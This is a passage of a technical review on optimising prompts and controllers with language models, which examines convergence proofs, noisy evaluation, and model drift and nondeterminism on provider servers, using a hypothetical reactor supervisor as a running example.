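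*STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies two causes of instability. The first is criticism of answers that were already right. In one example, revising a prompt with 74.1% accuracy based on a wrong answer raised its accuracy to 88.9%, while revising it based on a correct answer lowered its accuracy to 38.5%. That is an extreme case. In a wider comparison on three tasks, revising only from correct answers left accuracy within two points of its starting value. The second cause is specialisation. Repeated revision to fix hard cases produced a prompt of more than 1,000 tokens, and accuracy fell from 88.9% to 73.2% by the twelfth step.

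This seems to conflict with the finding that wrong labels do little harm. One possible explanation is that a wrong label makes a correct answer look like a failure, so the critic's feedback is still to work more carefully. The two teams used different models, which could also explain the difference.

STEVE revises prompts only from failures, and it accepts a revision only if

improvement on the hard cases > λ × loss on a sample of easier cases

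The program measures improvement on four hard cases and loss on 20 cases that the original prompt handled correctly. It multiplies the loss by a penalty λ, which starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.1 per step. A revision that fixes one hard case gains 25 points, so at first it can break three of the other 20 cases and still be accepted (1.5 × 15 = 22.5), but not four (1.5 × 20 = 30).

TextGrad left the prompt worse than it started in five of 30 combinations of task and optimising model, while STEVE never did. Xu and colleagues also tested newer models, with GPT-5.4 revising prompts for GPT-5.4-mini. On a hard counting task, accuracy rose from 18% to 44% with TextGrad and 52% with STEVE. Neither helped much on school maths problems, where the starting prompt already scored 98%. The rule's trade-off is sensible for general accuracy, but in a plant, one of the three cases lost under the rule might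 be the one where the supervisor has to shut off the heat.

### Attempts to recover a real gradient

Some researchers have tried to prove that textual feedback can act like a gradient. *Feedback Descent* (2025) acknowledges that such feedback is approximate, sometimes contradictory, and lacks the convergence guarantees of gradient descent. Under idealised assumptions, its analysis gives a fast convergence rate that does not depend on the number of dimensions. *TextBO* (2025) proves that generating many revisions and keeping the best imitates gradient ascent in the limit. This ascent takes place in the LLM's implicit embedding space, where each piece of text is represented by a list of numbers. An engineer with access only to the LLM's text cannot check whether that space has the shape the proof requires. The ascent also climbs an "acquisition function", here an estimate of the score plus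 a bonus for uncertainty, rather than the plant's true performance.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Discrete-Continuous Black-Box Prompt Learning for Language Models*, take a more direct route with a method called ZO-PoG. They make the prompt continuous, so that it has a slope, and then estimate the slope from measurements. The same trick works on the reactor's temperature target. At 71 degrees the cost is 121 and at 69 it is 81, so the slope at 70 is about (121 − 81)/2 = 20, which happens to be exact. ZO-PoG does this with a vector z that shifts the prompt's embedding. It picks a random direction u and a small distance μ, measures the loss L (the error on labelled examples) on either side, and computes

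g = u · [L(z + μu) − L(z − μu)] / 2μ

The method also makes the choice of starting words continuous by adjusting the probability of drawing each token from the vocabulary, rather than choosing tokens outright. It alternates between adjusting these probabilities and adjusting z.

The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth in both sets of numbers and has an upper bound, that the slopes vary by a limited amount between training examples, and that the parameters behind the token probabilities stay above a fixed positive floor. The step sizes must also be small enough for the smoothness constants, which nobody knows for a real LLM. Under these conditions, the average size of the slope falls to about ε after a number of model queries that grows as 1/ε³, so halving ε takes eight times as many queries. This kind of convergence is called sub-linear.

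A small slope does not guarantee a good prompt. In one test of ZO-PoG, Llama 3 judged whether sentences were grammatical. A hand-written prompt scored 60.5%, while ZO-PoG scored 48.1% with 20 adjustable tokens and 46.5% with 50. ZO-PoG beat the hand-written prompt on several other tasks, but the theorem cannot be used to distinguish those cases from this one.

The floor under the token parameters causes another difficulty. The number of samples the theorem requires at each step is inversely proportional to this floor, which Zhang and colleagues set to 10⁻¹¹ in their experiments. The requirement therefore includes a factor of a hundred billion and, taken literally, is for far more samples than anyone could draw.

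ZO-PoG's designers call it a black-box method because it does not need the LLM's internal gradients. But it must feed embeddings directly into the network, which a service that accepts only text does not allow. The experiments used RoBERTa-large, GPT2-XL and Llama 3, whose weights anyone can download. Zhang and colleagues say that methods that work on discrete tokens are more suitable for services such as ChatGPT.

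### Good controllers without a gradient

An LLM can optimise well without following a gradient. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, asked when an LLM could replace reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error. Their method, PromptPO, gives Gemini 3 Pro a Python description of what the controller can observe, what it can do and how it will be scored, but not the rules by which the environment changes. The LLM writes ten controllers as Python programs. After each one is tried, the LLM receives the best result, comments on it and writes ten more.

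PromptPO matched or beat the best reinforcement learning method in 15 of 19 simulated environments. In 11 it needed less than a tenth of the trials. Two of the 15 are grid puzzles that neither approach solved, so about 13 were useful successes. PromptPO also did well in simulations of insulin dosing, pandemic restrictions and motorway traffic.

Most of PromptPO's advantage over the reinforcement learning methods came from the LLM's prior knowledge. On the grid puzzles, PromptPO found its best controller in the first round, before any feedback, often by writing a standard planning algorithm. In one maze, the LLM reproduced the layout from public documentation, so Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill had to design a new one. The reinforcement learning methods started from scratch, so the comparison measures the value of prior knowledge as much as the quality of the search.

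PromptPO's four clear defeats were all in MuJoCo, a physics simulator where the controller sets the torque on each joint of a simulated body. On a second set of robot tasks, where the controller sets how far the hand should move, PromptPO learned faster than reinforcement learning every time. In both sets it wrote proportional controllers, which push in proportion to the error, and then tuned their parameters. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suspect that LLMs cannot reason well in words about fine continuous adjustments such as torques, and that sticking to proportional controllers ruled out better solutions. Choosing a reactor's temperature target once a minute is more like setting the hand's movement than setting joint torques, because the inner controller makes the finer adjustments.

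## The convergence proofs that exist and what they assume

A search will eventually find the best setting, even without using gradients, if it has some chance of finding it in every round and never discards the best setting found so far. Lee and colleagues used this idea to prove what they describe as the first convergence theorem for an LLM optimiser. Other researchers have since published results on how fast such a search converges, under extra assumptions about the LLM.

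### How the theorem works

In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, the table of past settings in each prompt has five rows. The LLM replies with five new settings, the program tests them, and the selector picks five of the ten for the next prompt. The proof goes like this:

1. The number of possible tables is finite. The LLM writes numbers as tokens, with a limited number of digits. The tokenizer in GPT-3.5-Turbo has one token for every string of one, two or three digits, which makes 1,110, and a few more for the decimal point, minus sign, comma and line break. A table of fixed size is therefore one of a finite number of token strings.
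2. The tables form a Markov chain. The prompt consists of fixed instructions and the current table, so the LLM's answer depends on nothing earlier. The proof also treats the reward as a fixed function of the setting. The current table then determines the probability of every possible next table.
3. Some tables contain a setting with the highest possible reward. Call these optimal tables.
4. The search never leaves the optimal tables. Elitist selection keeps the five highest rewards out of ten, so a best setting stays in the table once it has entered.
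5. From every other table, there is a positive chance that the next table is optimal. Because the number of tables is finite, one of these chances is the smallest. If it is p, the chance that the search has not found a best setting after t rounds is at most (1 − p)^t, which shrinks towards zero.

So the search finds a best setting with probability 1. Lee and colleagues write the last step with matrices, but the reasoning is the same. The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the reward, which may have any number of peaks. It also holds when answers are nonsense, because the selector rejects them.

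The theorem also covers a selector that shows the LLM only its latest answers, so a best setting can drop out of the table. If every table can follow every other with positive probability, the chain spends a fixed, positive share of rounds on each table in the long run, including tables without a best setting. Suppose a reactor search uses a one-row table, and in each round the LLM has a 10% chance of moving to 60 if it is elsewhere and a 30% chance of moving away if it is there. In the long run, the table contains 60 in only a quarter of the rounds.

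This failure means only that the best results are not guaranteed to stay in the LLM's prompt. The algorithm in the paper also records the best setting found so far outside the prompt. If every table has a positive chance, the search that shows only the latest answers will still reach a best setting eventually, and the record will keep it.

### The radio experiments

Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated radio networks. In the main task, three transmitters interfere with each other's signals, and the LLM sets the power of each on a scale from 0 to 999. The reward is energy efficiency, the data rate relative to the power used. For comparison, they ran a conventional algorithm that uses the reward formula from 50 random starting points and took the best result. They call this the locally optimal value, because each run finds only the best solution near its starting point.

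Five LLMs that shared one table reached, on average, 98% of the locally optimal value at iteration 20, when they had proposed 500 settings. They did better than a genetic algorithm, Bayesian optimisation and uniform random guessing with the same number of trials. In single-LLM runs, an LLM shown only the latest answers did worse than random guessing, so elitist selection matters in practice.

For another task, the researchers knew from an exhaustive search that the optimum was a base station with 77 antennas serving 72 users at about 8 watts. Three LLMs with elitist selection initially had a larger gap to this optimum than the genetic algorithm and random guessing. Their gap narrowed quickly after about 30 rounds and was the smallest of any method at round 100.

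The experiment closest to a safety question involved a shared power limit. In one version, the prompt stated the limit, and the LLMs' proposals almost never exceeded it. In the other, the prompt omitted the limit, and any proposal over it scored −1,000. The excess was large at first and fell below 1% of the limit only after about 30 rounds. This does no harm in simulation, but an engineer using the penalty version on real equipment would find the limit by repeatedly exceeding it.

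The experiments are good evidence that the method works on small problems of this kind, even with an LLM as old as GPT-3.5-Turbo. They are much weaker evidence for the theorem, because it implies nothing about what happens in 20 or 100 rounds.

### Random guessing has the same guarantee

All five steps of the proof also hold for a program that ignores the table and picks every setting uniformly at random, so that program has the same guarantee as the LLM.

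Three settings with 1,000 levels each give a billion possible actions. If one of them is best, each random guess has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it. The theorem still holds, but reaching a 95% chance of having found the best action takes about 3 billion guesses, or 600 million rounds of five.

An LLM may well have a smaller p than random guessing, because p is the smallest chance of proposing the best setting over all possible tables, including tables whose rewards point away from that setting. An LLM that follows the trend in such a table might give each of the three right numbers a chance of one in a million, and the right combination a chance of one in 10^18. The better an LLM is at following trends, the smaller this worst-case chance can become. So the theorem cannot explain why the LLMs beat random guessing in the experiments.

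Lee and colleagues also conclude that when L copies of one LLM propose settings from a shared table, the expected gap to the best reward shrinks in each round by a factor λ^L, with λ below 1. A round brings no improvement only if all L copies fail, and the chance of that is one copy's chance of failing raised to the power L. Over a finite number of rounds, the λ^L rate holds exactly only if the first table comes from a particular distribution, which depends on the LLM's unknown probabilities.

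They estimated λ by fitting a line to simulation results. With one copy of Falcon3-7B, a small open model, the base-10 logarithm of the gap fell by 0.0057 per round. Halving the gap reduces its logarithm by 0.301, which takes 0.301 / 0.0057, or about 53 rounds. Shrinking it to a hundredth takes about 350 rounds. In a reactor where each of the five trials in a round lasts an hour, halving the gap would take 11 days.

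With five copies, the fitted slope was 0.027, close to the predicted 0.028, and the gap halved in about 11 rounds. But each round tests 25 settings instead of five, so halving the gap takes about 280 trials, compared with about 265 for one copy. Extra copies save computing time, which helps when a simulator can run trials in parallel, but they do not reduce the number of settings someone has to try on a plant.

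### When the chance is zero

The proof depends on a positive probability of reaching an optimal table, which Lee and colleagues do not establish. They infer it because elitist selection never accepts a worse table, but rejecting worse tables does not ensure that the LLM will propose a better one. For the version that shows only the latest answers, they write that the probabilities are "generally positive".

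The sampling formula gives every token a positive probability, but LLM software commonly removes unlikely tokens before it samples. Chacón Sartori and colleagues describe the two usual filters. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (a number the engineer sets, unrelated to the p in the proof). Lee and colleagues include these filters in their formula, which gives every removed token a probability of exactly zero.

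Suppose the reactor's table favours high temperatures, and the LLM gives the target 70 a probability of 60%, 65 a 25% probability, 75 a 10% probability and 60 a 5% probability. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps 70, 65 and 75, which add up to 95%, and drops 60. Elitist selection leaves the table unchanged until the search finds a better target, so the LLM receives the same prompt in every round until then. If none of these three targets improves the table, the search will never propose 60.

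In the radio task, a top-k filter with k = 50 would leave at most 50 of the 1,000 possible values for each number. The first row of the LLM's answer could then be at most 125,000 of the billion possible actions, or one in 8,000. Lee and colleagues assume that the filter keeps the tokens the search needs, arguing that an LLM which understands the instructions will give numbers a high probability. This is reasonable for numbers in general, but the proof requires the filter to keep particular numbers.

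An engineer can avoid the problem by switching the filters off, or by replacing a small share of the LLM's proposals with uniform random ones. If one proposal in ten is random, each proposal has at least a one in 10 billion chance of being the best action, whatever the LLM does. This fully repairs the proof but makes almost no practical difference, which shows how little the theorem guarantees. Random proposals would also be a bad idea on a plant, since some would be unsafe.

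The proof also assumes that the reward is fixed and exact, so the same setting always gets the same score. On a real network, rewards are measured with some error, and radio conditions change as people move around. An elitist selector that records one misleadingly high measurement may therefore keep a poor setting indefinitely.

The proof also assigns no penalty to a trial, even though every trial changes what the base stations of a live network transmit. Lee and colleagues discuss the drawbacks of trials only as communication overhead to weigh against better performance. They also acknowledge that the method may perform poorly when the reward has many local peaks, although the theorem appears to cover that case.

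### Text generation as a Markov chain

Another theorem applies the Markov chain idea to the text itself, and its result is easily mistaken for a guarantee about optimisation. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) considers an LLM with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens. Each state of the chain is the text currently in the window, so the number of states is finite, roughly T^K. As the LLM generates text, new tokens enter the window and the oldest drop out.

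One convergence proof models an LLM's text generation as a Markov chain. It shows that the chain has exactly one stationary distribution, a set of long-run probabilities for the possible texts, and that it converges to these probabilities from any starting text. Convergence in this sense is unrelated to finding a good answer, and it would be harmful for an LLM supervisor. The long-run probabilities do not depend on the prompt, so the instruction "Keep the target below 65 degrees" would no longer influence the output. In practice, control software sends the instructions again with every request, so the text never gets long enough for this to happen.

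The useful part is what determines the speed. After n tokens, each probability is within

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

of its long-run value, where ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down and ε is the smallest chance of getting from one full-length text to another in K tokens. Again, the least likely event controls the guarantee. Since the chances of reaching all T^K texts add up to 1, the smallest cannot be more than 1/T^K. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary and room for 1,000 tokens of text, which is short by current standards, ε is at most 10^−5000. The bound is then correct but useless.

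Zekri and colleagues also trained a toy model that writes only 0s and 1s and sees three digits at a time. At a sampling temperature of 0.2, the chain had not converged after a million steps. It converged in about 300 steps at a temperature of 1 and about 30 at 2. A higher sampling temperature makes unlikely texts more likely, which proofs of this type require. But in the OPRO experiments, high temperatures led the LLM to ignore the record of past attempts, so raising the temperature to strengthen the guarantee would probably make the search worse.

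### A deadline that depends on coverage

To get a deadline, a theorem has to assume more about the LLM. Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026), in *SPLICE*, do this for the search for better prompt wording. Their method, also called SPLICE, divides a prompt into blocks, such as the role, the instructions and the examples, and an engineer can freeze any block that must not change. One step goes like this:

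1. An LLM criticises each of the best prompts found so far, up to W of them, block by block.
2. The proposer suggests k edits for each of these prompts. An edit rewrites one block or changes the order of the blocks.
3. The program scores every new prompt once on a fixed set of validation examples and stores the score.
4. An elitist selector keeps the W best prompts, old or new, but can reserve some of the places for prompts with a different parent.

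Because the selector is elitist, the best stored score never falls, whatever the LLM proposes.

The results about speed need an assumption called coverage. Under coverage, if a prompt is more than a tolerance ε short of the best, each proposed edit improves it with probability at least p*, where p* is above zero. With W = 4 and k = 3, a step produces 12 edits, and the probability that at least one of them improves on its parent is at least 1 − (1 − p*)^12. This lower bound is 72% if p* is 0.1 and about 1% if p* is 0.001.

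Improving on a parent is not the same as improving on the best prompt so far, so the deadline uses a slightly different number. Let p be the smallest chance, in any step, that the k edits to the leading prompt raise the best score by at least a fixed amount. Let K be the number of such gains that the search needs. If the starting prompt scores 65%, the best possible prompt scores 90%, the engineer will accept 85%, and each gain is worth at least 2 points, then K is 10. The theorem states that the search reaches its goal with a probability of at least 1 − δ after

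T = (2K + 8 ln(1/δ)) / p

steps. Each step is like the toss of a coin that comes up heads with a chance of at least p, and the search needs K heads. On average this takes at most K/p tosses, and the rest of the formula allows for bad luck.

With K = 10 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is about 44. The search then needs about 440 steps if p is 0.1, and 44,000 if p is 0.001. If each step took an hour, 44,000 steps would take five years. If each step required testing 12 new prompts on the plant for an hour each, the search would take 60 years.

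Coverage is a more realistic assumption than the one in Lee and colleagues' proof, which requires the LLM to have some chance of jumping straight to a best setting from anywhere. Under coverage, the LLM only needs some chance of finding the next improvement. Suppose a proposer for the radio task always moves one of the three powers up or down by one level, chosen at random. If each power starts 200 levels from its best value, a direct jump is impossible. But if every level closer raises the reward by the same amount, at least one of the six possible moves is always an improvement, so p is 1/6 and K is 600. The formula gives about 7,300 steps and the search would usually finish in about 1,300, while uniform random guessing would need billions.

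However, coverage fails wherever the search can get stuck. Suppose one block of the reactor prompt tells the LLM to answer in Fahrenheit, and another contains worked examples in Fahrenheit. Switching both to Celsius might raise the score, while switching only one might lower it because the instruction and the examples would conflict. In that case no single edit improves the score, so p* is zero and the theorem does not apply.

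Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove coverage and measure it through a proxy instead. The proxy describes the average case, but the assumption concerns the worst case. An LLM that improves 30% of the prompts it is given may have no chance of improving a particular prompt. A search that reaches that prompt will stay there or, as they put it, "stalls rather than regresses".

The search stalled in one of their experiments on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. They varied only the number of places reserved for prompts with different parents. The score stayed near 21% for all 13 steps with no reserved places, but passed 92% by the fourth step with at least one. The theorem's guarantee that the score never falls held in the stalled run too. Reserved places mattered much less on other tasks, so an engineer could not have counted on foreseeing this problem.

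Even when coverage holds, the theorem's goal is a high score on the validation examples, not high true performance. The deadline also assumes that retesting a prompt would give the same score. A separate bound in the paper covers repeated testing on new examples.

SPLICE had the best result on four of seven benchmarks and was within half a point of the best on the other three. But these results do not give an engineer the value of p needed to calculate a deadline from the formula.

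### A theory with a test

*Convergence Theory for Iterative LLM-Based Neural Architecture Search* (Adhikari, Timofte and Ignatov, 2026) compares its predictions with measured numbers, which convergence theories for LLM-based search seldom do. In the search it studies, an LLM writes programs that define neural networks. The search scores each network after one short round of training, keeps those that score above a threshold and differ enough from earlier ones, and trains the LLM further on the ones it kept. This method has the same loop of proposal, scoring and selection as prompt-based optimisation, but it is not prompt-based because the LLM's weights change in every cycle.

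They show that the loop is a form of the cross-entropy method, an established optimisation technique. It draws candidates from a probability distribution, picks the best, adjusts the distribution to make candidates like those more likely, and repeats. If ρ₀ is the share of good networks that the LLM produces at the start, their theory gives the share after t cycles as at least

1 − (1 − ρ₀)^t

This requires that training can make the LLM propose every good network with positive probability. The formula also gives the chance that t independent draws include at least one good network. The paper uses it to support a much stronger claim, that nearly all the LLM's output becomes good, without deriving that claim separately.

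With ρ₀ = 0.5, the formula predicts more than 95% good networks within five cycles. In an experiment with three LLMs and 22 cycles, the share levelled off at 73–76%. Adhikari and colleagues attribute the difference to training the LLMs with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. This limits what the LLM can learn, and they write that the assumption is "generically violated" for such models. Their theory still predicts that the share converges, but it does not give the value.

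Other predictions had mixed success. The average quality of the networks rose, as predicted, from about 0.62 to 0.68. The theory also implied that asking the LLM to change an existing program, instead of writing a new one, would make valid programs 2.23 times as common, but the measured ratio was 1.41. Another formula predicted how closely the ranking of networks after short training would match their ranking after full training. For the three LLMs it gives rank correlations of about 0.48, 0.10 and 0.10, where 1 is a perfect match. The measured values were much higher, at 0.93, 0.64 and 0.50, although the LLMs came in the predicted order.

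These comparisons show how an assumption that looks technical can account for a large error. An engineer who had relied on the 95% figure would have found about a quarter of the output below standard, with no sign of further improvement.

### Which models search well

Chacón Sartori and colleagues consider a general theory of LLM-based optimisation premature. The proofs for older methods do not carry over automatically, and the behaviour of the search depends on the history in the prompt, the sampling settings, and the software that checks and repairs invalid answers, as well as on the LLM itself. All search methods that never score the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over all possible score functions, so any claim that LLMs search better has to specify the kind of problem.

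Lee and colleagues' theorem does not contradict this view, because it is general only by assuming almost nothing about LLMs. Chacón Sartori and colleagues recommend starting with restricted claims, such as guarantees for a limited number of trials with a particular type of checked proposal, or measurable conditions under which an LLM's proposals improve.

The best measurements so far come from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*. They ran the same search with 15 LLMs on eight tasks, including planning short routes, improving prompts, finding equations that fit data, and writing rules for packing items into bins. Every LLM started from the same candidates and produced ten new ones in each of 30 rounds. Two runs per LLM on each task gave 72,000 candidates.

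LLMs that solved the tasks well without any search also tended to get better results with it, but LLMs with nearly equal starting ability often finished far apart. The share of rounds in which an LLM beat the best result so far explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as starting ability did, partly because a run that improves more often will usually end higher. The size of the steps is more informative. Good optimisers made frequent small improvements to existing candidates and gradually concentrated on one region, while weak ones kept jumping between distant ideas. How novel an LLM's proposals were did not predict its final result.

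To test whether small improvements were the cause, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of a good optimiser's proposals with those of an LLM that had similar starting ability but improved candidates less often. As the share of replacements grew, results got steadily worse on the route and packing tasks, and less consistently worse on a prompt task. This experiment is better evidence than the correlations, although they point out that swapping the LLM changes more than how often it improves a candidate. The LLMs were old, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, so the ranking of models is weak evidence about current systems.

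The findings fit coverage better than they fit the premise of Lee and colleagues' theorem. The LLMs that searched well did so by staying close to good candidates, which makes a direct jump to a distant optimum less likely. Staying close is efficient when the score has a single peak, but when it has several, an LLM that only refines its best candidates may settle on a lower one, and one could not predict this from its good record on other tasks.

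Zhang and colleagues also found that most improvements came in the early rounds. The coverage theorem assumes a single p that holds until the search reaches its goal, including for the last and hardest gains. An engineer who measured p over the first ten rounds and found 0.1 would calculate a deadline of about 440 steps. If p later fell to 0.01, the correct deadline would be about 4,400 steps.

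## Noisy scores and a model that changes

The proofs for elitist search assume that a prompt's score is exact and does not change. In practice, an engineer estimates a prompt's performance from a limited number of runs, and the LLM may behave differently a month later.

### How selection favours luck

Suppose an engineer has 100 prompts for the reactor supervisor, and each leads the LLM to choose an unsafe target in 2% of its decisions. The engineer tests each prompt on 100 decisions. The chance that a prompt has no failures is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so about 13 of the prompts will score 100%. An elitist selector keeps one of them. At one decision a minute, the LLM using that prompt will choose an unsafe target about 29 times a day.

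Even if a much better prompt is added to the hundred, the selector may not choose it. A prompt that fails once in 1,000 decisions will probably pass all its tests, but about 14 prompts will then have perfect records, and their scores cannot be used to identify the better one.

Ordinary accuracy scores have the same problem. If 100 prompts each answer 80% of questions correctly on average, and each is tested on its own set of 100 questions, the best score will typically be close to 90%. A search that tries more prompts will therefore tend to report a higher score even if it has found nothing better. Zhu and colleagues corrected their chatbot results for this effect.

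A lucky score also makes the selector more likely to reject better prompts later. Suppose a prompt with a true accuracy of 0.85 scores 0.93. A new prompt with a true accuracy of 0.90, tested on 100 examples, will score above 0.93 only about 12% of the time, so the selector will usually reject the better prompt.

### The price of fresh scores

One remedy is to test the leading prompts again in every round. Acharya and colleagues calculated how much testing this would take. With W kept prompts and k new ones from each, at most W(1 + k) prompts compete in a step. Suppose the program tests all of them on n new examples each and selects on these scores alone. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and each prompt gets its own examples, the chance that the best true performance among the kept prompts falls by more than ε in one step is at most

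W(1 + k) · exp(−nε²)

To keep this chance below δ, the program needs

n = ln( W(1 + k) / δ ) / ε²

With four kept prompts, three proposals each and a 5% risk, the logarithm is about 5.77. Limiting the loss to 0.2 then takes 145 examples. Limiting it to 0.01, a twentieth of that, takes about 57,700 examples, roughly 400 times as many.

Each of the sixteen prompts needs this many examples in every step. If each run occupies the reactor for an hour, one step would take more than three months (2,320 runs) for the looser limit and about 105 years for the tighter one. The looser limit is also poor protection, since a loss of 0.2 could turn a prompt that works 98% of the time into one that works 78% of the time.

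Lowering the risk takes far fewer extra examples than lowering the loss, because δ appears only inside the logarithm. The 5% applies to each step separately, so over twenty steps the bound on the total risk reaches 100% and there is no guarantee. Cutting the risk per step to 0.25% brings the total back to 5% and raises the number of examples required only from 145 to 220.

Scoring all the prompts on the same examples doubles the number of examples the bound requires. This doubling reflects the worst case in the proof more than normal practice, where sharing examples makes the comparison fairer because a hard set lowers every prompt's score.

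Acharya and colleagues mostly used batches of fewer than 145 examples per step, so they stored each prompt's first score and reused it. The winning prompt's stored score is the highest of many noisy measurements, so it tends to be too high, as they acknowledge. They report final accuracy on separate test examples, which removes this bias from the published figure, but the search may still have rejected a better prompt.

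### Averaging out the luck

Giving up elitist selection, in which a search always builds on its best candidate, would be a bad way to deal with noise. *POLCA* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, compares an elitist search with one that always builds on its latest candidate. Suppose scores are exact and run from 0 to 1, and each proposal has at least a 10% chance of a gain of more than 0.1. The paper's formulas then give about 100 proposals for the elitist search and on the order of 10 billion for the other.

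Their own method, also called POLCA, remembers many candidates and keeps testing the ones that look best. One round of the version they analyse goes like this:

1. For each stored candidate, the program takes the average of all its scores so far and adds a bonus of 2σ√(ln n / T). Here σ measures the noise, n is the planned number of rounds, and T is the number of times the program has tested that candidate.
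2. It tests the candidate with the highest total once more.
3. The LLM proposes a new candidate based on the result.
4. The program converts the new candidate's text into an embedding and discards the candidate if it lies within a distance ε of one already stored. Otherwise it tests the candidate once and stores it.

A candidate that scores well by luck rises to the top of the ranking, where further tests bring its average down. One that scores badly by luck has had few tests, so it keeps a large bonus and is eventually tested again.

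The theorem has three main conditions. Every candidate must have a fixed true performance, between 0 and a ceiling B. The noise must be sub-Gaussian, which means that very large errors are very rare. And from any candidate at least γ below the ceiling, the LLM must have a probability of at least δ₀ of proposing one that is better by more than γ. The expected number of rounds that the program spends on candidates at least γ below the ceiling is then at most, up to a constant factor,

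( B / (2γδ₀) + 64σ²N / γ² ) · ln n

where N is the largest number of candidates that the distance rule lets into the memory. Since ln n grows much more slowly than n, the share of rounds spent on poor candidates shrinks towards zero. Lee and colleagues' theorem has no equivalent for noisy scores.

Suppose B is 1, γ and δ₀ are both 0.1, each test is a pass or a fail (so σ is at most 0.5), and the memory can hold 100 candidates. The first term, for finding a good candidate, is 50. The second, for telling good candidates from poor ones, is 160,000. Even if the unstated constant is only 1, the bound is larger than n until n reaches about 2.3 million, so it is uninformative for shorter searches. Bounds of this type are usually very loose, and the method may need far fewer tests in practice.

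The condition on improvements is hard to meet near the ceiling. A candidate 0.11 below it must have a fair chance of gaining more than 0.1 in one revision, but Zhang and colleagues found that most improvements come early in a search. The distance rule is also risky for safety instructions. If the embeddings of "Keep the target below 65 degrees" and "Keep the target above 65 degrees" are close together, the program will discard whichever comes second without testing it. In their experiments, Ren and colleagues ran a different program from the one in the theorem. It ranks candidates by their plain average, with no bonus, and can work on several at once.

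In one experiment, POLCA tuned the instructions of a simulated customer-service agent for a shop, using ten tasks, and raised the success rate on those ten from 34.8% to 57.5%. On 105 other tasks, the rate rose from 39.2% to 42.5%, while two rival methods reached 41.7% and 42.2%. Most of the gain was specific to the ten tasks. Repeated testing had averaged out random variation between runs, but it could not correct for the choice of tasks. Similarly, an engineer could test a reactor-control prompt a thousand times on the same ten faults, and it could still fail on an eleventh.

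### When the provider changes the model

More testing helps only if a prompt's true performance stays fixed. Most engineers use an LLM on a provider's servers, and the provider can change what runs there.

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew attention to this in 2023, when they found large differences in how GPT-4 handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions between March and June of that year. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out that these were openly different versions. They looked instead for undisclosed changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model). They recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens and flagged a change when these moved far outside the endpoint's usual range.

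They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models (models anyone can download) running on hosting companies' servers. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a particular change, but Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly.

A shift in the response to "x" does not show that a model has become worse at any task. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured behaviour directly by asking LLMs how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. Facchini sent the same prompts to one dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and September 2026, with 5,400 calls each time. The overall pattern of nine measured preferences differed between the two years (p = 0.005). For example, extra investment for founders with French names disappeared, though no single difference was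 significant under the study's strictest test. A repeat five weeks later detected no change.

Something behind the fixed name probably changed, but the evidence is incomplete because the software used in 2025 did not record which model had answered. Claude Fable 5.1 changed faster, with its preference for founders from elite universities growing from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks. This difference passed the strict test, but Facchini repeated each model's run only once, so ordinary variation between runs may account for part of it.

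The other three models from the 2025 test were no longer available a year later through the route Facchini had used. In October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down the GPT-4.1 version, although its stated policy is six months. In the same month, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, but nothing in the model's responses indicated the change. A reactor supervisor tuned on the older model would have kept running on the newer one.

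Faults can have the same effect as deliberate changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) mentions routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) says that a large enough shift in behaviour in regulated software may require a new assessment or even a report to the regulator.

### Different answers to the same prompt

On most servers, identical prompts can get different answers even at a sampling temperature of zero, where the software always picks the token with the highest logit. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced the main cause in September 2025.

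Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which its software adds numbers. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies". The logits for one user's prompt therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can reverse their ranking and change the rest of the answer.

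In one test, the same request sent 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum. Suiche notes in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* that the model was Qwen3-235B and that all the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. When the test was repeated with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

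If the reactor supervisor's logits for "60" and "70" are 2.0000 and 1.9999, other customers' traffic could change which temperature target it chooses. Traffic also varies with the time of day, so a prompt that passed its tests overnight might behave slightly differently at noon.

### A prompt that grows

The search also changes the LLM's behaviour, because it keeps adding results to the prompt. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave LLMs a few points from an unknown curve and asked them to predict its value at other points. An optimiser can use such predictions to decide what to test next.

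Given the same data points, the predictions improved when the prompt named the right type of curve and got worse when it named the wrong type. Lei and Cooper also found that when an LLM gave all its predictions in one answer, the predictions were more consistent with each other but fitted the data less well than when it gave them one at a time.

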